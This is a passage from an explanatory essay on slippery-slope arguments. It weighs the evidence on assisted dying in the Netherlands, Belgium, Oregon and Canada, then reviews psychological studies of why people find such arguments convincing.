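The fall doesn't prove that the law protected anyone, because doctors may have changed what they do or how they describe it. Doctors kept 8% of dying patients under continuous deep sedation until death in 2005, and 23% in 2021. BioEdge (2025) raises the possibility that some doctors now use sedation where they would once have ended a life without a request. Some deaths are also hard to classify. In 1% of all deaths in 2021, doctors said they were treating symptoms but had given more morphine than the symptoms required.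 That is about three times the rate of acknowledged life-ending without a request, so the result depends heavily on how we classify these deaths. Their share seems to have shrunk since earlier surveys, whereas we would expect it to grow if doctors were increasingly hiding killings among them.

A more awkward problem is that by 1990 Dutch courts had already been excusing doctors who performed euthanasia under certain conditions, a practice that began in 1984. The surveys can therefore test the 2002 law but not the earlier decision to tolerate euthanasia. An opponent could say that the slide had already happened by 1990.

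Belgium is a better comparison because it had no similar period of official tolerance before its 2002 law. *Age-based disparities in end-of-life decisions in Belgium* notes that the 1998 and 2007 surveys used an identical questionnaire. In Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north, doctors ended life without an explicit request in 3.2% of deaths in 1998, 1.8% in 2007 and 1.7% in 2013. Over the same years, euthanasia rose from 1.1% of deaths to 1.9% and then 4.6%. Of the three years, the rate of ending life without a request was highest in 1998, when all euthanasia was still a crime. When Flemish doctors had not discussed the decision with the patient, the reason they gave was usually that the patient was in a coma or had dementia.

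Among countries where assisted dying is illegal, there is no clear pattern in how often doctors end a patient's life without a request. In *End-of-life medical decisions in France*, Pennec, Monnier and colleagues (2012) asked doctors about deaths in December 2009, when euthanasia and assisted suicide were illegal in France. Doctors had deliberately ended life without a request in 0.6% of those deaths, a higher rate than the Dutch one at the time. In a survey of six European countries in 2001 and 2002, Denmark had about the same rate as the Netherlands despite its ban, but Sweden and Italy had lower rates. Legalisation is therefore not the main factor in how often doctors end life without a request.

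Opponents have a stronger case when they point to patients who cannot request death. In 2005 Dutch paediatricians published the Groningen Protocol, which sets conditions under which doctors may, with the parents' consent, end the lives of newborns who are suffering hopelessly. In 2024 the Dutch government made similar rules for some terminally ill children between one and twelve. Such cases are rare, and the protocol was partly an attempt to regulate what some doctors were already doing. Still, Dutch doctors and officials openly accept ending the lives of some patients who have not chosen it.

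Advanced dementia is harder to classify. In 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that a doctor may act on a written request for euthanasia from a patient who has since lost the ability to make decisions. Supporters would say that the patient asked for this and that honouring her request respects her. Opponents would say that she can no longer confirm the request and may seem content. Because the two sides disagree about what counts as a request, no survey can settle whether this is euthanasia on request.

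### Pressure on vulnerable people

Even if doctors never act without a request, poor, old or disabled people might ask to die because they feel like a burden. Margaret Battin and colleagues (2007), in *Legal physician-assisted dying in Oregon and the Netherlands*, looked for signs of this in Oregon's official reports and the Dutch surveys. They compared people who had an assisted death with the wider population, reasoning that vulnerable groups should be over-represented if they were under pressure.

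The researchers found no evidence of heightened risk for the elderly, women, people with little education, the poor, the disabled or chronically ill, minors, people with psychiatric illnesses, or racial and ethnic minorities. Uninsured people in Oregon weren't over-represented either. Only people with AIDS had a heightened risk. On the whole, people who had an assisted death were better off and better educated than others.

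Ilora Finlay and Rob George replied in 2011 that these are the wrong categories. A rich, well-educated man may want to die because he is depressed, has just lost his wife or cannot bear to depend on anyone, and he will still count as privileged in the statistics. They cited a study of 58 Oregonians who had asked for help to die, 15 of whom had depression. Eighteen of the 58 obtained a prescription. Three of those 18 had depression, and all three used the prescription to end their lives.

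They also argued that the elderly use Oregon's law most. Whether that is true depends partly on the comparison, since most people who die are old. The elderly can account for most assisted deaths and still be less likely than younger dying people to choose one.

The criticism about depression seems right. Averages for large groups can rule out a strong tendency for assisted dying to fall on the poor or uninsured, a common prediction, but they cannot show that each person chose freely. Three people are also too few to estimate how often depression leads to an assisted death, and it is unclear whether depression was the deciding factor for those three. The study was also done too early to cover Canada, where many of the current worries about disability began.

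### How Canada widened its rules

Canada calls the practice medical assistance in dying, or MAID. A law allowing it took effect in the province of Quebec in 2015, and doctors say in Global News' *How Quebec has influenced medical assistance in dying across Canada* (2026) that it helped lead to the federal law. The Supreme Court of Canada did more to bring about the federal law when it ruled in *Carter v. Canada* (2015) that a total ban violated the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The court said that competent adults should be able to have help if they had a "grievous and irremediable" condition that caused them intolerable suffering, and it did not require that they be dying.

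In its June 2016 law, Parliament itself added the condition that a person's natural death be "reasonably foreseeable". Jean Truchon and Nicole Gladu, who had severe disabilities but were not near death, challenged the restriction, and in 2019 a Quebec court agreed that it violated their Charter rights. The federal government chose not to appeal. In March 2021 Parliament opened MAID to people whose death was not reasonably foreseeable, with extra safeguards. Officials call this route Track 2 and the original route Track 1.

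The reasoning behind a precedent seems to have driven the change between 2015 and 2021. If intolerable suffering entitles a dying person to an assisted death, someone who faces thirty more years of such suffering seems to have at least as good a claim. This is close to Hinton's kind of slippery slope, in which a first step removes the principle people need to oppose the next one.

The chain is weak if its first step is the 2016 law, because that law narrowed eligibility for a while. If Parliament had passed nothing, the court's ruling would have applied directly, without any requirement that death be near, as it did for eleven days that June before the law came into force. The chain is much stronger if the first step is the court's ruling, because the later widening followed from the ruling's reasoning.

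The next step in the chain, extending eligibility to people whose only condition is a mental illness, has stalled. The 2021 law at first excluded them. Senators argued that the exclusion was discriminatory, and Parliament agreed to let it expire after two years. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-41* (2026) describes what followed. Parliament postponed the expiry to March 2024 and then to March 2027. In June 2026 a parliamentary committee recommended against the expansion, and in October the government introduced Bill C-41, which would keep the exclusion with no expiry date.

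Under the expiry clause, eligibility would widen automatically unless MPs passed a law to prevent it, so opponents of the change had to act, when normally its supporters would. MPs have passed two such laws and are considering a third. The equality argument remained, but it met a practical objection. *Liberals table bill restricting access to MAID for mental illness* (Aiello, 2026) reports that most of the experts who appeared before the committee opposed the change, and that it can be very hard to determine whether a mental illness is irremediable. This gave MPs a reason to distinguish mental illness from physical illness, although a court may yet reject it.

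But the same bill would widen access by letting people with a disease such as Alzheimer's request MAID in advance, before they lose the capacity to consent, in provinces that have passed their own laws to allow it. Quebec began accepting such requests in 2024, when federal criminal law still prohibited them. Quebec's practice seems to have driven this proposed change by making a federal ban harder to maintain.

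### Why Oregon's rules stayed narrow

Oregon has relaxed some rules since its assisted dying law took effect in 1997. Since 2020 patients who are about to die can skip the waiting period, and since 2023 patients need not live in Oregon. But the law still requires patients to be adults, to have an expected six months or less to live, and to take the drug themselves, so it has not moved from assisted suicide to euthanasia. The American states that followed Oregon copied the six-month limit.

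One likely reason is that the courts did not intervene. The US Supreme Court decided in 1997 that the Constitution contains no right to assisted suicide, so an Oregonian with a chronic illness cannot do what Truchon did. Another is that Oregon's six-month limit is fairly definite, whereas "reasonably foreseeable" is open to argument. Doctors can still stretch the limit, for instance by counting patients who would live longer if they accepted treatment, and opponents in Oregon complain about this.

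The Dutch law is worded more loosely. It requires unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement, but it has never required patients to be dying. Legislators kept the criteria open so that they could change with opinion in society. Over the years, the committees that review cases have given more weight to the patient's own experience of suffering, so eligibility has widened even though the wording of the criteria has not changed. A prediction that eligibility will widen is therefore fairly good for a law with open criteria or one that rests on a constitutional right, but rather poor for a law like Oregon's.

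### Why the numbers rise

The number of assisted deaths has gone up almost everywhere. Oregon recorded 16 in 1998 and 376 in 2024, which was still under 1% of deaths in the state. The number rose much faster in Canada. The table is based on Health Canada's *Sixth Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada* (2025).

| Year | All MAID deaths | Growth on the previous year | Track 2 deaths (death not foreseeable) | Track 2 share of all MAID deaths |
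|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7,469 | 36.8% | 18 | 0.2% |
| 2021 | 10,066 | 34.8% | 224 | 2.2% |
| 2022 | 13,199 | 31.1% | 469 | 3.6% |
| 2023 | 15,427 | 16.9% | 625 | 4.1% |
| 2024 | 16,499 | 6.9% | 732 | 4.4% |

In 2024, medical assistance in dying (MAID) accounted for 5.1% of deaths in Canada. This was still the latest national figure in June 2026, when *Medical assistance in dying has been legal for 10 years in Canada* (Ireland, 2026) marked the anniversary.

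Track 2, which the 2021 amendment created, accounts for only 714 of the 9,030 extra deaths between 2020 and 2024, or about 8%, though people often blame the amendment for the rise. The rest were people whose deaths were reasonably foreseeable and who could in principle have qualified under the 2016 rules. The amendment may also have contributed by removing a ten-day waiting period for people on Track 1, but the total was already growing by more than a third a year before it passed.

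A rise in assisted deaths after legalisation doesn't show that legalisation caused it. Dutch euthanasia rose from 1.7% of deaths in 1990 to 2.6% in 2001, before the law took effect, and fell back to 1.7% in 2005, just after it did, but those figures don't show that legalisation reduces euthanasia either. Rates may also rise because populations age and religious belief declines, and a public that increasingly wants control over death may both vote for a law and make more requests. Some of the apparent increase may be deaths that doctors concealed when the practice was illegal.

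Legalisation still clearly has some effect. Canada could not have had 16,499 legal assisted deaths without a law, and some of those people would otherwise have lived for months or years. Attitudes also seem to have changed. Agnes van der Heide, who led much of the Dutch research, told the South China Morning Post that patients seemed more willing to ask and doctors more willing to agree. The lawyer Penney Lewis, quoted in BioEdge, expected an increase because doctors grow more confident with practice and more patients start asking.

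The most recent Dutch increase came from doctors granting more of the requests they received. Patients made an explicit request before about 8% of deaths in both 2015 and 2021, but the share of requests that doctors granted rose from 55% to 67%. This doesn't necessarily mean that doctors lowered their standards. The most common reason for not granting a request was that the patient died before the doctor had decided, so quicker decisions would also raise the share.

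### The same figures in two arguments

An opponent can make a strong case from these data without exaggerating. In 2016 Canadian politicians presented the requirement that a patient be close to death as a central safeguard, and it lasted less than five years. They have since postponed the next expansion twice rather than reject it. More than 60% of the Track 2 patients who answered a question about disability said they had one, so a state that often fails to provide disabled people with decent housing or care now also offers them death. In March 2025 the UN committee on disability rights urged Canada to repeal Track 2 for similar reasons.

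Dutch evidence adds to the worry. A third of doctors there feel pressure from society to perform euthanasia. The Dutch doctors' federation, the KNMG, supports the law but warns against treating euthanasia as normal medicine, because patients might then increasingly claim it as a right. Van der Heide has similarly warned that people may feel more inclined to ask for assisted dying as it becomes more normal. Review committees found that doctors had broken the rules in only 44 of 42,396 cases between 2017 and 2022. An opponent may take this as a sign of lax review, since the committees meet after the patient has died and rely largely on the doctor's account.

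A supporter can take the same 44 cases as evidence that doctors are careful, and we can't tell from the figures alone which reading is right. Other figures support the supporter's case more clearly. Growth in Canada's MAID numbers is slowing sharply. Nearly 96% of those who received MAID in 2024 were people whose death was foreseeable, and most of them had cancer. Assessors found 26% of the Track 2 requests in Health Canada's figures ineligible, compared with 3% on Track 1. Recipients do not come disproportionately from poorer neighbourhoods, although this doesn't measure patients' own incomes.

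The two sides disagree most about the badness premise, the claim that wider eligibility is a disaster. Truchon saw the 2019 ruling as the end of an injustice, while many disability campaigners took it to mean that disabled people's lives are the kind a doctor may reasonably help to end. More data on eligibility won't resolve this disagreement, because both sides already agree that eligibility widened.

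Nearly everyone regards killing people who want to live as a disaster, but of the outcomes that legalisation is said to lead to, this one has the weakest evidence. The best-supported version of the argument predicts something that many people welcome.

### The argument in recent legislative debates

Critics of assisted dying in other countries now commonly cite Canada as a warning. In June 2025 the British House of Commons voted 314 to 291 for a bill to allow assisted dying for terminally ill adults with less than six months to live. Vachon (2026), in *Canada's MAiD Regime Faces a Reckoning*, writes that British critics pointed to Canada as proof that eligibility can expand quickly, and that a private member's bill has since been defeated. Vachon, who opposes Canada's law, adds that France and Illinois have pressed ahead anyway.

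Her use of the numbers shows how such warnings can overreach. She contrasts 1,018 deaths in 2016 with 16,499 in 2025, but the second figure is for 2024, and MAID was legal across Canada for only about half of 2016. Deaths still rose very fast, mostly because more dying people used the law rather than because of the broader eligibility she warns about.

In Canada, opponents have spent these two years trying to stop assisted dying from expanding further. *Canada Debates Bill to Stop Euthanasia of Mentally Ill People* (Schadenberg, 2026), an article from an anti-euthanasia campaign, follows a private member's bill on mental illness that MPs debated in December 2025 and September 2026. The government then adopted much the same policy in Bill C-41. Supporters of wider access now describe a slope in the opposite direction. In *Federal Government to Indefinitely Extend Mental Illness Exclusion*,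 MAiD in Canada, Magennis and Carlson (2026) complain that a temporary exclusion has been extended repeatedly and is about to become indefinite.

In November 2026 MPs voted by 225 to 89 to send Bill C-41 to a committee for study. According to The Canadian Press' *Liberal MAID committee chair wants separate votes for mental illness, diseases* (2026), some Conservatives and at least one Liberal want to split the bill. An MP who wants to exclude mental illness but fears advance requests must now accept or reject both. Two votes would let Parliament exclude mental illness without allowing advance requests.

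How well the Canadian warning applies to Britain depends on what drove the widening. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. They can declare it incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, but Parliament then decides what to do, and the European Court of Human Rights has so far left countries considerable freedom on assisted dying. A Canadian-style ruling would therefore have much less force in Britain. British opponents can still argue that later Parliaments would choose to drop the six-month limit, perhaps after hearing from patients just outside it. For that they would need evidence about British voters and MPs, and the Canadian court cases supply very little.

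## Why people find these arguments convincing

A British voter may find the warning about Canada persuasive without knowing what widened the rules there or whether the same thing could happen in Britain. In 2006, Corner and colleagues published what they regard as the first experiments on when people accept slippery slope arguments, which logicians had long described as a fallacy. Psychologists have since found that people respond to some things that ought to make an argument more convincing, such as the probability of the last outcome, but also to things that ought to matter less, such as how smoothly the story runs.

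### Likely outcomes and terrible ones

In the first of the 2006 experiments, 60 psychology students at Cardiff University each read four short scenarios. The topics were legalising voluntary euthanasia, introducing identity cards, supplying newspapers to a small shop, and stopping the post to houses with vicious dogs. Each scenario ended with a slippery-slope argument, and the students rated how convincing it was from 0 to 10.

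The researchers varied how bad the outcome was and how likely it seemed. In one version of the euthanasia scenario, the predicted outcome was more "medical murder", and the British Medical Association expected difficulty writing clear guidelines for doctors. In a milder version, the predicted outcome was only that other patients would feel their lives were less worthwhile, and the association reported that most patients were unconcerned.

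The students found an argument more convincing when its outcome was more probable and when it was worse. Arguments with a likely and very bad outcome scored highest, those with an unlikely and milder outcome scored lowest, and the two mixed kinds scored about equally. The students were therefore responding to the two quantities that the decision rule uses, not just to familiar wording.

But they did not clearly multiply probability by loss, as the rule requires. Under that rule, an increase in probability should matter more when the outcome is worse. Going from a 10% to a 20% chance of C adds 10 units of expected loss if C is a loss of 100 units, but only one unit if C is a loss of 10. In the students' ratings, the two influences seemed to add up instead. The researchers suspected that they had tested too few people to detect the difference. Corner later ran the experiment three more times,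 and the combined ratings of 313 people still showed no reliable sign of multiplication.

A scale that stops at 10 may hide some of the effect, since an argument that already scores 8 has little room to rise. Alternatively, people may treat a terrible outcome as a reason in itself, whatever its probability. That would help explain the appeal of what LaFollette calls apocalyptic slippery slopes, which depend only on how bad the outcome is.

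The experiment shows that people use evidence about how likely an outcome is when somebody supplies it. Each scenario included such evidence, which made the listener's task easier than usual, because listeners without it have to guess.

### Accepting a warning about something unlikely

People can think C is unlikely and still see the point of the warning. Haigh, Wood and Stewart (2016), in *Slippery Slope Arguments imply opposition to change*, asked 45 students about 24 arguments, including one that legalising voluntary euthanasia would lead to legal involuntary euthanasia. On average, the students put the probability of the last outcome at 0.18, or 0.25 if the first step happened. They rated the outcomes as very undesirable, at about 82 out of 100.

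The researchers conclude that the arguments made the outcomes seem more likely. Their method doesn't show this, because the students gave both figures with the argument in front of them, and no comparison group gave figures without seeing it. The students may have thought that A made C more likely before they read the argument.

A small increase in the probability of C could justify refusing A. A difference of 0.07 gives a break-even ratio of about 14, so refusing is the better choice if C is more than 14 times as bad as A is good. The difference A makes is somewhat larger than 0.07, because the figure of 0.18 already includes the cases where A happens. If the students gave A an even chance, 0.18 would be the average of 0.25 with A and 0.11 without it. The difference would then be 0.14, and the break-even ratio about 7.

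Even so, another 45 students did not find these arguments especially persuasive. They rated their agreement that the speaker had made a persuasive argument on a scale from −5 to +5. Their average was close to zero when the speaker opposed A, and clearly below zero when the story had described the speaker as supporting A.

This fits the other results in the same paper. When 23 people wrote down what they could infer about the speaker's attitude, they said in 77% of cases that the speaker opposed A. A speaker who supports A and then warns that it will lead to C therefore seems to contradict himself. In an eye-tracking experiment, students took about 2.2 seconds to get past the second half of such an argument, compared with 1.9 seconds when the speaker opposed A.

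It is partly reasonable to trust speakers less when they support a policy that they warn will lead to harm. Someone who supports voluntary euthanasia while warning that it will lead to involuntary euthanasia, for example, probably doesn't believe the warning or doesn't mind the result. But the speaker's attitude is only weak evidence about whether the warning is true. A good opinion poll or set of school records is equally good evidence whatever the speaker wants.

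### How one case moves a boundary

Many slippery-slope arguments rely on the idea that accepting one case will make the next one look acceptable. In their second experiment, Corner and colleagues tested both whether this happens and whether people find an argument more convincing when it is likely to happen. They invented a dispute in Finland over which places deserved the status of "Outstanding Natural Beauty", which would stop all further housing there. A place qualified if it had an unusually high number of large animal species, but nobody had said how many that was. The students saw some earlier decisions:

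| Place | Animal species | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A | 114 | Not eligible |
| B | 149 | Not eligible |
| X | 179 | For the students to judge |
| I | 194 or 218 | Eligible |
| D | 224 | Eligible |
| C | 259 | Eligible |

Half of the students who judged place X learned that place I had 194 species. That put X 15 species away from I and 30 away from B, and 11 of these 15 students said that X was eligible. The other 15 students learned that place I had 218 species, which put X 39 species away from I and so closer to B. None of them said that X was eligible.

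Another 30 students instead judged an argument in which a housing association did not much mind protecting place I but warned that this would lead to protection for X as well. They rated the warning 4 on average when place I had 194 species and 2.6 when it had 218. They found the argument more convincing in the same situation in which other students had been more willing to extend protection to X. With only 15 people in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result suggests that some people who accept these arguments have noticed a real tendency.

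People find these arguments convincing because most everyday categories have no exact definition, so they classify a new case by comparing it with earlier ones. Someone who learns that a 10-kilogram dog is underweight will probably conclude that a similar dog of 10.5 kilograms is too. Each case added to a category can then be compared with the next one, so the boundary can keep moving.

Anneli Jefferson's survey article *Slippery Slope Arguments* (2014) repeats an example that Bernard Williams borrowed from Nelson Goodman. The Dutch forger Han van Meegeren sold increasingly poor imitations of Vermeer's paintings. Experts compared each new one with a set of accepted Vermeers that already included some of his forgeries, so it seemed to belong. Once they removed all the forgeries from the set, they could see how bad the later ones were. The example suggests that people can check for a slide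 by comparing the latest case with the original ones and leaving out everything they accepted in between.

In their 2011 paper, Corner and colleagues confirmed that people rate a slippery slope argument as stronger when the outcome is more probable. They also found that the more alike the start and end of the slope are, the more likely people are to put them in the same category and the stronger the argument seems. People's confidence in their classifications also predicted how strong they found the argument, although this relationship depended on how similar the start and end were. A warning that legalising one mild drug will lead to legalising a slightly stronger one should therefore persuade more people than a warning that it will lead to legalising machine guns.

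### Similar in what way?

Jiménez-Leal and Gaviria (2013) point out in *Similarity, causality and argumentation* that the Cardiff experiments compared cases along a single numerical dimension. Counting animal species makes similarity easy to measure, but few real disputes can be compared by a single number. Jiménez-Leal and Gaviria wanted to know what happens when two things are alike in some ways and different in others.

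Researchers gave 132 university students scenarios in which a government had to decide whether to allow a new drug or fertiliser. A table compared four features of the new substance with those of a banned one, and the two had one, two or three in common. For some students, the shared features included the one that mattered causally, which in the fertiliser scenario was a high concentration of nitric acid. The students took this feature into account when they judged the strength of a slippery-slope argument, and the researchers conclude that similarity in causal properties is crucial.

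This is a sensible way to judge similarity, and it lets a critic ask whether the reason for accepting the first step also applies to the last. Cannabis and heroin are both illegal drugs that people take for pleasure, but a heroin overdose is far more likely to kill. If voters accept cannabis because it rarely kills anyone, that reason doesn't support accepting heroin.

Speakers can also misjudge what other people will find similar. Jefferson returns to the campaigners who warned that same-sex marriage would lead to marriage with animals. Someone who thinks both are deeply unnatural may sincerely see one as a short step from the other. Most people see many differences between them, and accepting one would not lead them to accept the other. The campaigners wrongly assumed that everyone else grouped the cases as they did. To predict a slide, we need to know how voters or judges will compare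 the cases, and our own sense of similarity may be a poor guide.

Jefferson also argues that if A and C seem very similar, anyone who objects to C will probably dislike A as well. So the people who find the argument most convincing may be those who were against A from the start, and Jefferson thinks honesty requires them to admit it. A colleague who privately thinks every resit is unfair should say so, instead of talking only about what resits might lead to. The prediction can still be useful as a separate argument. It also makes sense by itself if the colleague sees a clear difference between one resit and fifty but expects other teachers to overlook it.

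### When a middle step makes a story more believable

A speaker can also make a chain more convincing by describing how it would unfold. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two events together more probable than one of them alone. In one experiment, they asked some people for the probability of a flood somewhere in North America in the next year that would drown more than 1,000 people. They asked others for the probability of an earthquake in California that would cause a flood and drown more than 1,000 people. The second group gave higher answers, typically 3.1% compared with 2.2%. The earthquake and flood cannot be more probable, because every flood that fits the second description also fits the first.

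Naming an earthquake as the cause makes a flood easier to imagine, and people tend to mistake this ease for a higher probability. Worst-case chains can have the same effect. A story in which allowing a resit leads students to demand more resits, until grades lose their meaning, may sound more believable than a simple warning that grades will lose their meaning, although the story covers only one of the ways that could happen.

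Anderson et al. (2025) found that people rated everyday arguments as more logical when the middle step was included. They asked 500 people in the United States to rate six arguments on a nine-point scale. Some read the full chain, which in one argument began "If Dan spends that extra $5 today, tomorrow he'll spend an extra $20" and ended with Dan completely broke. Others read only that if Dan spent the extra $5, he would soon be broke.

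This result resembles the conjunction fallacy but doesn't prove that people committed it, because the researchers asked how logical the arguments were, not how probable the events were. The longer version makes a more specific prediction, but it also gives a reason for it. Somebody who hadn't considered that overspending might become a habit could reasonably think Dan's ruin more likely after reading the middle step. They would commit the fallacy if they considered both versions and still thought ruin by that particular route more probable than ruin by any route.

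*Interpolating causal mechanisms* (Stephan, Tentori and colleagues, 2021) reports what looks like the opposite effect. In seven experiments, people received the same data about a cause and an effect, but some learned that the cause produced the effect directly and others that it worked through an intermediate step. Those who knew about the intermediate step judged the effect to be less probable given the cause, though the data supported the same answer for both groups. The researchers call this the paradox of knowing more.

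One explanation is that people confuse discovering a step in the chain with adding one. Noticing a step that was always there doesn't change the overall probability, but people tend to react as though it were a new step that might fail.

The two results probably differ because the participants had different information. Those in the experiments by Stephan and colleagues already had data connecting the cause to the effect. They didn't need a mechanism to believe in the connection, so the extra step mainly reminded them of something that could go wrong. The people who read about Dan had no data, and without the middle step they had no reason to connect $5 with financial ruin. They were also rating an argument, and people naturally rate an argument higher when it includes a reason.

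Researchers could test this explanation by giving people the same chain with and without data and asking how probable the last outcome is. If the explanation is correct, including the middle step should raise the estimate when there are no data and lower it when there are. For now, it suggests that listeners may find a chain too believable when they have only a vivid story, but may also make the opposite mistake and trust good figures for the whole chain less after seeing how many steps it contains.

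### Thinking for longer

If smooth stories persuade people because they feel right, stopping to think should make the stories less persuasive. Anderson et al. tested this by asking 501 people to rate the same kind of everyday argument. They told some participants to think carefully instead of following their intuition, asked them to tick a box promising to do so, and made them wait ten seconds before each rating scale appeared. These participants rated the arguments 4.00 out of 9 on average, compared with 4.49 for those who answered as usual.

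The difference is modest, about 0.3 of a standard deviation. Both averages were below 5, the rating for "neither illogical nor logical", so even the people who answered quickly found the arguments slightly illogical on average. The result doesn't show that these arguments fool almost everyone who answers without stopping to think.

People who have just promised to think carefully may also guess that the researchers expect them to be more critical. And because all the arguments were like textbook examples of the fallacy, the experiment can't show whether careful thought makes people better at judging slippery slopes or just harsher towards all of them. To find out, the researchers would have to include some good arguments, such as the doctor's reason for avoiding a drug that the patient will need in ever larger doses. Careful thinkers should rate that argument higher than other people do.

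### Political differences

Psychologists had reasons to expect several links between people's politics and their acceptance of slippery-slope arguments. People with extreme views might like the arguments because they offer simple answers. Liberals might accept them more easily because, according to some researchers, liberals are more willing to broaden categories of harm, such as by counting emotional neglect as "abuse". Conservatives might accept them because they dislike change or rely more on intuition.

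Across 14 surveys, Anderson et al. found that only conservatism was consistently linked to rating these arguments as more logical. People who were one standard deviation more conservative typically rated the arguments 0.24 standard deviations more logical (average β = 0.24). The association was similar in the United States, the Netherlands, Finland and Chile. Holding extreme views made almost no difference on average.

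An association of 0.24 is fairly small. Political views account for only about 6% of the variation in the ratings (0.24² ≈ 0.06). Many liberals therefore rated the arguments as more logical than many conservatives did, and someone's politics is a poor predictor of how they will judge a particular argument.

The researchers think conservatives accept these arguments more readily partly because they rely more on intuition. In one survey of 404 people, they measured this reliance partly with trick questions. In one question, Emily's father has three daughters, the first two are named April and May, and respondents must name the third. Many people answer "June", but the answer is Emily. More conservative people scored higher on a combined measure of intuitive thinking, and this statistically accounted for part of their greater acceptance of the arguments.

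That survey cannot show that intuition was the cause, and the experiments meant to provide stronger evidence gave mixed results:

| Comparison | Link with conservatism in full chains or normal conditions | Link in the comparison group | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chain or a plain statement without a chain | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Full chain or the same chain without its middle step | 0.20 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
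| Normal answers or careful thought | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.105 |

A p-value shows how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Only the experiment that removed the middle step met this standard. In the deliberation experiment, conservatives who thought carefully rated the arguments nearly a full point lower than other conservatives did, while the drop for liberals was about a fifth of a point. However, the test that directly compared the two groups was too uncertain to show that deliberation affects them differently.

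The choice of arguments also limits what we can learn from the surveys. The researchers avoided political subjects and used examples about cookies, lateness and washing dishes. One was a warning that students who redo a test will want to redo every assignment, just as the colleague at the school says about resits. This keeps political loyalties from affecting the ratings, but leaves open how people judge arguments about guns, abortion or surveillance. Liberals might accept a slippery-slope argument against a new police power that conservatives would reject. The researchers suggest that people with extreme views may be more susceptible when an argument supports their own side.

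To see whether liberals and conservatives differ in slippery-slope thinking in ordinary political talk, researchers collected more than 57,000 comments from four American Reddit communities, two liberal and two conservative. They had ChatGPT rate how much each comment relied on such thinking, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (a lot). The averages were 0.47 in the conservative communities and 0.40 in the liberal ones, only a tenth of a standard deviation apart. The difference was statistically significant largely because there were so many comments.

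The ratings were also imprecise. Two of the researchers rated 391 of the comments themselves, and their ratings matched ChatGPT's exactly on 67.5% of them. The agreement score, corrected for matches that would happen by chance, was 0.34, where 1 means perfect agreement. Such ratings can still show an average difference in a large sample, but they are much less reliable for any individual comment.

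### Religion, punishment and distrust

Religious belief may explain some of the political difference. Anderson, Ruisch and Kouchaki (2026), in *Slippery slope thinking links religiosity to punishment*, surveyed 381 Americans and found that more religious people were more inclined to accept slippery-slope arguments (correlation 0.33). Conservatives were too, but the link with conservatism fell to almost nothing (0.03) once the researchers took religiosity into account. Performance on the trick questions was essentially unrelated to accepting the arguments, which fits badly with the 2025 explanation based on intuition. However, the two papers combined their measures differently, and a single survey isn't conclusive.

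The researchers found stronger links with two other attitudes. People were more inclined to accept the arguments if they believed in karma, the idea that good and bad deeds bring matching results, or thought minor lapses of self-control were immoral. The examples may have contributed, because many begin with a lapse of self-control. Someone who thinks eating an extra cookie is slightly wrong may see it as closer to a serious failure. But the examples don't fully explain the link, because the researchers also used a questionnaire with general statements such as "Small concessions often go from bad to worse."

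The researchers then tried to change how people thought about self-control by having some of them read about an ancient warrior who considered it morally important. This did not make people more inclined to accept slippery-slope arguments overall. It strengthened the link between religiosity and accepting these arguments, which the researchers had expected to weaken, so they treat the result as tentative.

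People who accept slippery-slope arguments also tend to favour harsher punishment, perhaps because they expect a petty thief to go on to worse crimes. This link appeared in American and Indian samples but was weaker in Türkiye. Also in Türkiye, the link between religiosity and slippery-slope thinking was no longer statistically significant after the researchers allowed for age, gender and politics.

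The general statements came from a questionnaire in *On a slippery slope to intolerance* (Adelman, Verkuyten and colleagues, 2021). The researchers treated belief in slippery slopes as a trait that varies from person to person. People who scored higher agreed more with real slippery-slope arguments and had more negative attitudes towards groups other than their own. They also tended to trust others less and feel less in control of their lives, though the 2026 American survey found almost no link with either.

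These links may help explain why some people generally find such warnings more believable. If you expect officials to abuse every new power, you will expect a gun register to lead to confiscation. But these links don't show that distrustful people are wrong. Where officials often abuse their powers, trusting people may be the ones who misjudge the risk. To find out who judges the risk better, researchers would need to compare people's predictions with what later happened, as participants in the worry study did with their own fears.

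### Should we avoid these arguments altogether?

Like LaFollette, the philosopher David Enoch thinks there is a case for giving up these arguments, but he makes it with a slippery slope argument of his own. In *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* (2001), he argues that slippery slope arguments rely on our imperfect ability to draw distinctions and keep to them. If teachers always recognised the difference between an interrupted test and a late essay, and always acted on it, they would have much less reason to fear allowing the first resit.

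But to separate good slippery-slope arguments from bad ones, we also have to distinguish the boundaries people will respect from those they will blur. Enoch argues that if we are imperfect at drawing distinctions in general, we will make mistakes about this one too. Someone who starts by using only good slippery-slope arguments will therefore slide into using bad ones. Here, A is using a good argument and C is relying on bad ones. The conclusion is that we should not use any slippery-slope arguments.

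This conclusion also counts against Enoch's own argument, which is a slippery slope. He can still use it to tell people who trust such arguments that, by their own standards, they should stop, though people who never trusted them don't need it.

Corner and Hahn reply that Enoch's argument fails on conceptual and empirical grounds. The experiments provide some evidence against it. The Cardiff students gave higher ratings to arguments with more probable outcomes, and they found the warning about place X more convincing when X was more likely to gain protection. People therefore have at least some ability to tell strong slippery slope arguments from weak ones.

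It is less clear whether they have enough. Jefferson thinks the researchers may be too optimistic, since people disagree about which moral cases are similar and can be quite wrong about what others will accept. The Cardiff students also had the relevant evidence. A voter who hears a one-line warning during a campaign has much less evidence, and Enoch's worry is most plausible in such cases.

But imperfect judgment isn't enough to support a complete ban. We are also imperfect at telling good medical advice from bad, and we would be worse off if we ignored all of it. Enoch's conclusion follows only if using good slippery-slope arguments makes us accept many more bad ones, and if the harm from those outweighs the benefit of the good ones. Under a complete ban, the counsellor could not warn a recovering alcoholic about a single drink. Fumagalli (2025) goes further in *A novel type of precautionary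 argument for situations of severe uncertainty*, defending a precautionary slippery-slope argument for cases where science leaves policymakers very unsure what will happen.

But the Finnish experiment also gives Enoch some support. When students learned that a borderline place had won protection, they became more willing to protect the next one. People who accept a borderline slippery-slope argument may likewise become more willing to accept a slightly weaker one. Researchers could test this by having people judge the same weak argument after seeing others accept either a strong one or a doubtful one. If standards do slip this way, insisting on evidence for every link would be safer than accepting any argument that seems about as good as the last.
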